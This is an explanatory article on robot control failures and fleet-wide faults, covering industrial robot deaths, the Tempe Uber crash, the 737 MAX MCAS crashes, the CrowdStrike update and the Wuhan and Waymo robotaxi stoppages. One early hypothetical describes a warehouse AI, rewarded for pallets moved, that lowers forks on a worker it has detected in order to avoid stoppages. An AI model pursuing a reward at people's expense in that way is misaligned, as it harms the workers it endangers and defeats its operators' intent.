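# Robot control failures across whole fleets, and the fear of machines turning against their operators

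## What does it mean for a robot to turn against its operator?

A robot control failure happens when a robot moves, or fails to stop, in a way its operator did not want. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the machine and is responsible for directing it, such as a warehouse company, a taxi service or an army. For decades such failures stayed local because a welding arm in one factory had little connection to one in another. Many robots, vehicles and drones now belong to fleets, groups that share a design, software or a remote service, so a fault in the shared part can affect the whole fleet at once. People who worry about this often speak of machines turning against their operators. The phrase covers several very different events, and an ordinary industrial accident is enough to show how they differ.

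On 9 December 2015 an alarm sounded on a driverless forklift in a water bottling plant in Washington State. The plant's forklifts steered by lasers and reflectors, and each had sensors that stopped it when something was in its path. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and set off the sensors. A 45-year-old dock coordinator seems to have bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull one of these strips away. The forklift then resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. This reconstruction comes from the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary account by a state team that investigates deaths at work. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to trigger the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which kept the forklift still until someone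 reset it by hand. Otherwise it restarted by itself as soon as its sensor field was clear.

An investigator who knew only that the forks had come down on a man could suspect a malfunction, such as a worn hydraulic valve giving way and dropping the forks without any command from the software. Another possible explanation is a misjudgement, in which every part works but the control system registers an empty space where a man is kneeling. The bottling plant death is closest to this second case, but the match is loose because the forklift did exactly what its designers had specified. Their rule treated a clear sensor field as a clear space under the forks, and the man was probably outside the field.

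The same injury could also result from a hijacking, in which somebody breaks into the plant's network and sends the command to lower the forks. The forklift then works correctly but obeys the wrong person. Or an AI system running the warehouse might pursue an aim of its own. If its training rewarded pallets moved per hour, it might have learned to prevent stoppages, and so lower the forks even though it had correctly detected the man. Researchers call this misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend.

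Only misalignment resembles an uprising. A broken valve moves a machine without any aim, a machine with a mistaken sensor reading serves its operator's aim badly, and a hijacked machine serves a human intruder's aim. These causes need different remedies. A better camera can reduce sensor errors, but it won't stop an intruder with a stolen password or correct a misaligned system that already locates a person accurately. Evidence about one cause is also weak evidence about another, so the number of maintenance workers crushed by robots doesn't show whether AI systems will rebel.

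The boundaries are not always clear. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a worker who wore the remote control of a demolition robot at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which drove forward and pinned him to a wall. The command was genuine and came from the operator, but he gave it by accident.

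### The layers of a control system

A control system consists of the sensors, software and actuators that turn measurements and goals into movement. The sensors (cameras, laser scanners, gauges in the joints) produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a description of the surroundings, such as where a pallet is and which way a person is walking. A planner uses that description and the goal to work out what to do next, such as a route or a sequence of arm movements. Many times a second, a low-level controller compares the actual position of each wheel or joint with the planned one and corrects the difference. The actuators (motors and hydraulics) produce the movement.

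A separate safety circuit and, usually, a remote service sit outside this chain. The safety circuit is wired to emergency stop buttons, cage doors and light curtains, and can cut the power regardless of the planner's output. The remote service is a set of computers elsewhere that assign jobs to the fleet and send over-the-air updates, which are new software delivered to many machines through a network. Some fleets also have remote assistance, human staff elsewhere who answer the queries a robot sends when its confidence in a decision is low.

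Many robots lack some of these layers. Murashov and colleagues wrote in 2016 that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. An arm of this kind repeats its programmed path whether or not a person is in the way, so a cage is needed to keep people out of its reach.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 clearly shows how a fault travels through the layers. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when a self-driving Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the last seconds from the investigation files. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Perception then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and after each switch the system could no longer use her earlier track to predict where she was heading. With 1.5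 seconds left, the system classified her as a static object, and the planner only slightly adjusted the car's course. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle again and registered an emergency. It then waited one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in to filter out false alarms and reduce violent braking. An alarm sounded when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, but the system had no provision for emergency braking once a crash was imminent, because its designers relied on the human test driver to step in.

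She had been looking down, away from the road, for about a third of the trip, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. The perception error therefore led to a death because no backup was in a position to correct it. The police calculated that Herzberg needed 2.1 more feet to get clear. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, and since the flaws were in the software's design, any other car running the same version presumably had them too.

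A learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training data rather than from written rules, can sit at several points in the chain. Learned models are most common in perception, but they can also handle planning and the low-level control that keeps a legged robot upright. A vision-language-action model combines perception and planning in a single neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. With such a model, an investigator may find no intermediate record showing that the system mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle, the kind of record that made the Tempe crash so easy to explain.

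Engineers have traditionally kept learned models out of the safety circuit because they want a stop that works the same way every time. That separation is under some pressure. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint contrasts older industrial robots, which follow fixed rules, with humanoids, whose AI works on statistical likelihoods. It also describes a new safety system from the chip designer Nvidia that interprets sensor data about hazards and halts the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the paper that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This should prevent many unnecessary stops, but it also makes the safety layer depend on an interpretation of the scene, which can be wrong in ways that a door switch cannot.

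### Stopping safely, and failing together

A failure is dangerous if the machine can hurt someone, rather than just stop working. Falling forks are a dangerous failure in a forklift, but a breakdown in the aisle is not. For autonomous vehicles, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state, usually a stop, that the designers want the vehicle to reach when it cannot continue.

A robot that has stopped can still be dangerous. The forklift in the bottling plant had stopped, but it killed the dock coordinator because it could start again without anyone's permission. A two-legged robot can be dangerous even if it never restarts. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds, and if one loses power "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Journal. Neura Robotics, a German maker, says its 176-pound model first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't,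 collapses onto itself. An expert panel of the International Organization for Standardization is working on the stability problem and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

All of this concerns one machine. Describing fleets takes three more terms, which an office example can illustrate. Half the staff call in sick on the same Monday in winter. Unrelated illnesses would rarely coincide like that, so this is a correlated failure, meaning several failures that happen together more often than they would by chance. If they all ate the same bad canteen lunch on Friday, it is a common-cause failure, in which one cause directly affects many. If a cold spread from desk to desk, it is a cascading failure, in which each case makes the next more likely.

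A faulty update sent to every forklift in a warehouse can make them all fail from a single cause. If one forklift stalls and the ones behind run into it, the failure spreads from one machine to the next. More distance between the forklifts would help prevent the pile-up, but not the failures caused by the update.

### Deaths from single machines

Estimating the harm a fleet could do requires a baseline for the harm robots do individually. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the best American figure, 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then checked each case by hand. By comparison, 5,070 American workers died of injuries on the job in 2024, according to the trade magazine Safety+Health.

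The typical case is an industrial accident rather than a rampage. Thirty-four of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and where the files describe the task, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Robots serving die-casting and injection-moulding machines account for six deaths, forklifts and welding robots for four each, and presses for three. About three quarters of the deaths happened in manufacturing. In every individual investigation that Layne describes, including the one at the bottling plant, nobody had shut off and locked out the power before a person came within the robot's reach.

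On 21 September 2026 a pallet-loading robot crushed a worker in his forties at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, and he died four days later. Workers had gone in to deal with a fault that had stopped the robot. According to the daily 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), police suspect that a colleague climbed out first, assumed the other man had too, and switched the machine back on. In the slightly different account by 설 (2026), *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, staff had told the workers to leave, and nobody noticed that one of them was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The investigation was still open when both reports appeared.

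Layne thinks the figure of 41 is probably too low, because he searched short case descriptions that might not mention a robot. NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety where he works, had earlier announced 61 robot-related deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Looser criteria for what counts as a robot could explain the difference, since no agreed definition exists and Layne kept only confirmed cases. By either count, there were at most a few deaths a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since added a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure", used from the 2023 data onwards. This should make later counts easier, but the code is listed among safety measures that failed to protect someone, and it is unclear whether a forklift that restarts as designed would qualify.

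The deaths Layne counted held steady at seven to nine in each five- or six-year block, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed anything like that trend, the risk per robot fell considerably. Injury data from Ohio also suggest a falling risk. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, with the yearly number down by 51% over the period. Fixed-base robots accounted for 87% of the claims, and in 85% the worker missed a week of work or less. In nearly a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power, and people strained their backs lifting its parts or walked into it.

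Only one of the Ohio claims was for a death. Layne counts six deaths in Ohio over a longer period, and the claims come from a state insurer that covers only about two thirds of the state's workers, so they may well leave out some of the worst accidents.

Other counts of serious accidents are less complete. Suresh and colleagues cite 77 severe injuries in American federal reports from 2015 to 2022. Sanders and colleagues analysed them in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which singles out finger amputations for prevention because they were common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

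None of the cases in these studies involves a hijacker or a machine with an aim of its own. This is weak reassurance, because Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and a machine that repeats a fixed path cannot be misaligned in any interesting sense. Machines that run on learned models have a much shorter history, and most of the known deaths involving them are from car crashes. Besides Herzberg's death, Macrae lists fatal crashes in 2016, 2018 and 2019 of Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. Makers of humanoid robots told the Journal that they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed, but the robots were only just entering factories and warehouses at the time.

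## How does a control system come to act against the people using it?

Humanoids, self-driving cars and aircraft on autopilot all rely on feedback control, in which a low-level controller constantly measures and corrects the movement of each wheel or joint. The error is the distance between where the machine is and where it should be, and the gain is the strength of the correction. With a gain of 10 per second, an arm 10 cm from its target moves towards it at 100 cm per second and slows as it gets closer. Without measurement delays, the arm would settle smoothly on the target. If measurements arrive late or corrections go in the wrong direction, the arm can thrash with great force, even though its goal has not changed.

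### Corrections that make the error grow

Some delay is unavoidable, because sensors, computers and motors all take time. Let x(t) be the error at time t, k the gain and d the delay. The arm then moves according to

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

which means that its speed now depends on the error d seconds ago. Suppose that k is 10 per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the arm starts at rest, 10 cm from its target. For the first 0.2 seconds the controller acts on the old reading of 10 cm, so the arm travels 20 cm and is already 10 cm past the target when the first sign of movement reaches the controller. The next few readings still place the arm short of the target, which carries it on to 15 cm past. The correction for that mistake then throws it 21 cm to the other side. Each full swing takes about three quarters of a second and is nearly twice as large as the one before.

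With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the arm overshoots by only 5 cm, swings back past the target by about 2 cm, and soon settles. The loop is stable only if k times d is below π/2, or about 1.57. The product is 1 here, compared with 2 in the first example.

The limit comes from the borderline case, in which the arm's swings neither grow nor shrink. This motion has the form x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the arm swings. Putting it into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωd) on the right. For positive ω, the smallest delay that makes the two sides equal has ωd = π/2 and ω = k, so kd = π/2. This delay is a quarter of a full back-and-forth swing, so the strongest correction arrives as the arm passes its target, when it needs none. An arm that worked well on a test bench can therefore become unstable if a slow network or an overloaded processor adds a tenth of a second of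 delay.

A reversed sign is worse. If someone swaps two motor wires or mounts a sensor backwards, the arm moves away from its target. Even without a delay, the equation becomes x' = +k x, and the error grows as x(t) = x(0)e^(kt). With the same gain of 10 per second, an error of 1 cm becomes about 1.5 m in half a second, since e^5 is roughly 148. The equation then gives a speed of almost 15 m a second. Real motors usually can't move an arm that fast, so it would run at its top speed until it hit something.

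### Humanoids that fight a rope

A loop can also fail because its corrections have no effect on the error. Engineers design a balance controller assuming that pushing against the floor will right the body. If the robot is hanging in the air, or a rope is holding its head, the same motion has a different effect and the measured tilt remains. Some controllers add up the error over time, which makes the correction stronger the longer the tilt lasts.

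A video from May 2025 shows an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, thrashing violently in a factory with people close by. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that a tether at the head could make such a robot register a loss of balance and respond with "dramatic corrective movements". This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

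In a later case, the handler himself gave a cause. Cix Liv, whose team develops fighting robots that people pilot through virtual-reality headsets, posted a clip of an H1 named DeREK flailing on a crane until the crane fell over. According to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, he explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy is a program, now usually a learned model, that controls all the joints together. Dynamic Business interprets the accident as a feedback loop in the balance system. The policy had probably also learned to balance only with its feet on a floor. If so, hanging from a crane was outside its training data, and there was no reason to expect it to respond sensibly.

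Liv's explanation fits the mechanics, but he is the only source for it. Nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt because he asked people to make it go viral so he could pay for repairs.

Situations outside the training data should become more common as humanoids leave factories. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a summary of his own Forbes article, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit considers homes far harder to prepare for than factories because of their children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in saying so, although the point about homes is hard to dispute.

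Control software can also start while the robot is in the wrong operating mode. The *H1 User Manual*, written by the reseller MYBOTSHOP, tells users to check that the robot has entered "Develop Mode" before they start their own control software. Otherwise commands can conflict and the robot can jitter unexpectedly. Presumably the robot's built-in controller and the user's program then both command the same joints, each correcting movements that the other has caused. The manual warns of this but doesn't mention an accident.

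Several other widely shared mishaps have no usable explanation. In February 2025, a Unitree robot lunged at a festival crowd in Tianjin, and VnExpress' *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* gives only "software glitches" as a likely cause. The Journal report in Mint describes one humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China, but gives no cause for either.

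### How often each cause occurs

The records of a single robot are a better guide to how common these faults are than viral clips, because people share the dramatic ones. Sentry is an underwater research vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution sends to the deep sea, typically for 12 to 24 hours, and its operators write a report after every dive. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz analysed the reports on 445 dives, which cover about 5,400 hours under water.

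Thierauf and Scheutz found at least one failure event in 192 of Sentry's dives, or 43%. Sentry still completed its mission in 168 of these, and the other 24, about 5% of all dives, ended early. Hardware faults such as flooded sensors were the most common cause but not the majority, and software, the environment and human mistakes also accounted for a substantial share. Some of the software faults were mundane, such as a duplicate process that kept important sensor data from reaching the navigation system. Thierauf and Scheutz give no percentages for the four causes, so we can't tell how much more common hardware faults were.

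A hardware change can send a robot off course even when nothing is wrong with its controller. Before one dive, Sentry's crew had attached a methane sensor to one side of the vehicle, and above 0.6 metres a second the sensor's uneven drag pushed the robot off its planned lines. The crew ran the following surveys at lower speed.

Two language models first sorted the reports and agreed on only 68% of the categories, so the researchers settled the remaining 123 by hand. They also counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even one caused by bad weather. Deep water puts unusual stress on hardware, and nobody is in the water with Sentry, so most of these faults could only end its work. The study is good evidence that faults in autonomous robots are frequent and have mixed origins, but it gives little idea of how often they injure people.

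### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings caused software to push their noses down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise them. The crashes killed 346 people, making this the deadliest known case of automation working against its operators.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which was new on the MAX. The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack, and if it is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It lowers the nose by turning the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

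The official account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX because of earlier instrument faults. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because an American repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. A test after installation should have caught this. The engineer said the aircraft had passed, but he hadn't recorded the values, and the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

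On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS lowered the nose 12 times before the crew stopped it with two switches that cut off the stabilizer's electric motor. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work this out. They landed safely, but in their written report they didn't mention the switches or the stick shaker, a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for the whole flight. The crew who took the aircraft the next morning couldn't learn about either from the log.

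Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings followed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off because it works only when they are retracted. Nearly three minutes later the crew retracted them again, and MCAS acted more than 20 times in about five minutes. The captain raised the nose each time with an electric trim switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

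In a working feedback loop, lowering the nose would have brought the reading back to normal. At one point on this flight, the right sensor showed minus 3 degrees while the left still showed 18, so the software's condition for lowering the nose was still met however low the nose went.

The captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer searched the handbook and worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over the controls without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little and ended up pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, when the regulations allow for no more than 75. The aircraft kept descending and hit the sea about a minute after the handover.

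Neither pilot had any reason to know that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had agreed. Boeing reasoned that it worked in the background and pilots weren't expected to encounter it in normal flight. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an automatic nose-down command, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, so a pilot's most natural reaction no longer stopped the nose-down movement. An alert that warns when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree might have helped crews and mechanics, but it didn't work on aircraft without an optional display. According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed this before the MAX entered service.

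Boeing considered an unwanted MCAS command in its safety analysis, but rated the hazard as "major", a category that did not require a detailed study of how single faults could cause it. The original design could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, enough for two uncorrected activations to reach the full nose-down position, but it never simulated a fault at that limit. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would respond within about three seconds and trim away the whole effect each time.

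The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation. He used the trim switch only after MCAS had finished, about eight seconds later. KNKT calls this understandable because he was reacting to a heavy column and did not know about the system causing it. The intermittent trim movement also did not look like the continuous runaway that pilots had learned to recognise, and the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

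In the following days Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on unwanted nose-down trim and the FAA issued an emergency directive, but the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019, just over four months after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right sensor's never went above about 15.

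This time the crew used the cutout switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the system's third command had no effect. But the stabilizer was still set well towards nose-down, and the pilots had to pull with 80 to 110 pounds of force to hold the aircraft up. Its speed rose past the 340-knot limit, which made the tail's nose-down force harder to overcome. After about two and a half minutes the pilots used the electric trim again, which required turning its power back on. About five seconds after their last input, MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft dived into a field, killing everyone on board.

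One aircraft's sensor was badly calibrated, and the other's failed suddenly in flight. The software on both aircraft, and on every other MAX, turned either kind of fault into a dive. About 250 MAX aircraft were in service when flight 610 crashed. Boeing had recorded 25 stick-shaker warnings, false or genuine, shortly after takeoff on its 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. Most came from angle-of-attack faults. A fault of this kind was very unlikely on any single flight but almost certain to happen over the life of a large fleet.

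Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. The Ethiopian report names MCAS and the false sensor input as the probable cause, and Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022) quotes the lead investigator blaming Boeing for not disclosing the problem "early and attentively". The American accident board, the NTSB (2022), published its own comments after the Ethiopians left them out of the report, and complained that the report paid too little attention to human performance. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, among them the single sensor, the bad repair, the missing log entries and poor teamwork in the cockpit. The crews' mistakes probably mattered, since the Denpasar crew survived the same fault. But Boeing's design depended on ordinary pilots quickly diagnosing a system nobody had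 told them about, which seems to me an indefensible way to manage a known hazard.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing says the new version of MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer farther than a pilot can counteract with the column.

### How far an aircraft resembles a robot

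The 737 accident is a fair comparison with a robot failure because both involve the same chain of sensors, software and actuators. The cause was a misjudgement much like the one in the bottling plant, not any aim of MCAS's own, and as in the Tempe crash, the designers relied on a human to step in. Engineers who count on a human as the backup have to show that this person will understand the fault in time, and a warehouse worker or passer-by will generally have far less training than an airline pilot.

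The biggest difference is that an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Cutting the power would have stopped a forklift from doing further harm, although a humanoid might still fall on someone. A faulty control system on an airliner can also endanger well over a hundred people at once, while a robot arm can usually reach only a few. The 346 deaths are therefore not an estimate of what a similar software fault would do in a warehouse.

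In other respects, the comparison may understate the risk from robots. The MAX went through years of certification and carried recorders that let investigators reconstruct its last minutes almost second by second. Few commercial robots have comparable certification or recorders. MCAS was also a fairly simple written rule, so once Boeing understood the flaw, it could add a check between the two sensors. If a learned model reacts badly to a situation outside its training data, there may be no single rule to correct, and its developers can't easily tell which other situations would cause the same reaction.

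## How can one fault reach a whole fleet?

Every 737 MAX had the same software flaw, but the two crashes happened months apart because a separate sensor fault triggered each one. Many machines can fail on the same day if one event triggers the flaw in all of them, or if they all depend on something external, such as an update, a remote service or the staff who answer their requests for help.

### A design flaw that many machines meet at once

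On 10 February 2007, twelve American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. Several hours into the flight, their navigation and communications systems failed. The pilots tried rebooting them without success, according to Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007). Time reported that one pilot reached the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, but the jets still had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* adds that the pilots reportedly had only visual contact with the tankers, so thick cloud could have made the return far more dangerous.

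The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system but declined to give details. According to Time, the software contained no instructions for crossing the International Date Line. iTnews thinks the change of longitude caused the trouble, rather than the change of date, which is plausible given how programs handle longitude. Longitude runs up to 180 degrees west and then switches to 180 degrees east. Programs often store west as a negative number, so two points just either side of the line become −179.99 and +179.99. On the route to Okinawa, these points are about 2 km apart. A program that subtracts one from the other gets 359.98 degrees, almost a full circle of the Earth, and any speed or heading it calculates from that will be absurd.

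Reports differ on how many jets failed. All twelve turned back, but Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* says that only six had navigation trouble. If so, the same software and the same trigger made failure much more likely but not certain, and the Air Force has not explained why the other six were unaffected. Extra jets would have been little use as a backup, because they would have carried the same code across the same line. But the common cause made the repair simple. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed was rushing one software fix to Hawaii and that the squadron expected to try again within the week.

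### A faulty update

The F-22 software flaw went unnoticed until the jets reached a particular place. An update can also put a new flaw into machines that had been working. The best-known example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which did not involve robots.

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors business computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a small file of detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory past the end of the supplied values. Falcon runs in the innermost layer of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

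CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, often before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time, and at some companies this took days.

The computers that failed were servers, office machines and airport terminals, so nothing heavy moved. But robots get over-the-air updates in much the same way, and a small data file can change a robot's behaviour as much as new code can. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, suspended operations in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault. It isn't clear whether an update had introduced the fault.

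The danger of a bad update depends on when it causes trouble. If the update stops the robot's computer from starting, the robot will probably stand still. An update with the wrong braking distance is more dangerous, because the robot starts normally and then drives using that distance. Companies can limit both kinds of damage by sending an update to a few machines first, which CrowdStrike had not done with its faulty update.

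### A remote service that stops working

Robots can also fail together when their own software is working. A robotaxi's driving software runs mostly on board, but the car depends on remote computers for bookings, monitoring and contact with human staff. If those computers fail, many cars lose these services at once.

This may be what happened in Wuhan, where Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of them stopped in the road. A traffic police officer gave that number in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, which a Reuters report in The Standard quotes. Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

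One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the app kept showing his trip as active while nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger reported that the system hung up whenever he pressed the emergency button, and that he had to call the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. But FintecDaily relays the account of a passenger who reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away.

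Police said all passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some stayed in their seats because they were afraid to step into fast traffic. Videos appeared to show other drivers hitting stopped cars from behind. If the videos are genuine, luck was part of the reason nobody was hurt.

The official finding on the cause is very thin. Police called it a "system failure" in their first statement and said that the investigation was continuing. More specific explanations come from people outside the investigation:

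- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that lost communication between the cars and the central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software.
- An unnamed industry insider told The Paper that some unexpected event had probably triggered the cars' safety self-check, as FintecDaily recounts.
- 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) asserts that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a result, but gives no source.

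These explanations are compatible, since a car that loses its connection could well fail a self-check and stop. None of them explains what broke the connection, or why roughly nine tenths of the city's fleet were not counted among the stopped cars. Perhaps many were parked at the time, or only part of the network failed. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their conclusions. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu still hadn't.

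If the cars did lose their connection, their designers had chosen a poor minimal risk condition for it. Stopping in a live traffic lane replaces one hazard with another. Zhu thinks the cars should have pulled over, and Lu's car did eventually leave the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance with its onboard system.

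Chinese authorities responded to the Baidu outage by halting new permits for driverless cars in April, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new trials or expand to other cities. The suspension also held back Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, whose services were running normally. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, and permits began to return city by city in July.

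Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan stayed shut for about four months. Residents filmed its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by 3 August people could order rides in three districts. Users in one of these districts, Caidian, complained of long waits with no car accepting their order. On 18 August Apollo Go changed the risk notice that customers agree to. The notice now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

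### Too few people for too many questions

A similar incident happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, three months before Wuhan, and its cause is better documented. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes sends a confirmation request to remote assistance before the car crosses. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days out of caution. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the blackout produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. The staff fell behind, and cars stood in the streets waiting for an answer.

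As a hypothetical example, suppose 800 cars share a remote assistance team that can clear 50 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, so the team has almost four times the capacity it needs. Then the lights go out, and each car sends a request after every eight minutes of driving. The team now gets 100 requests a minute and can clear only 50, so after one minute about 50 cars are waiting.

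The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 400 cars are driving and 400 are waiting. The 400 driving cars send 50 requests a minute, which the team can just handle, and each waiting car gets its answer after eight minutes. If half the team is then unavailable, the queue levels off with only 200 cars driving and 600 waiting, and the wait triples to 24 minutes.

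A small team can normally serve a large fleet because the cars need help at different times. During the blackout, many cars needed help at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, testified to the city's supervisors that the cars coped well at first, but that requests for help overloaded the system as the blackout lasted into the evening.

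Waymo has not published how many requests it received per minute, but Waymo (2026) says about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Senator Ed Markey asked seven American companies about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests any of these teams could handle.

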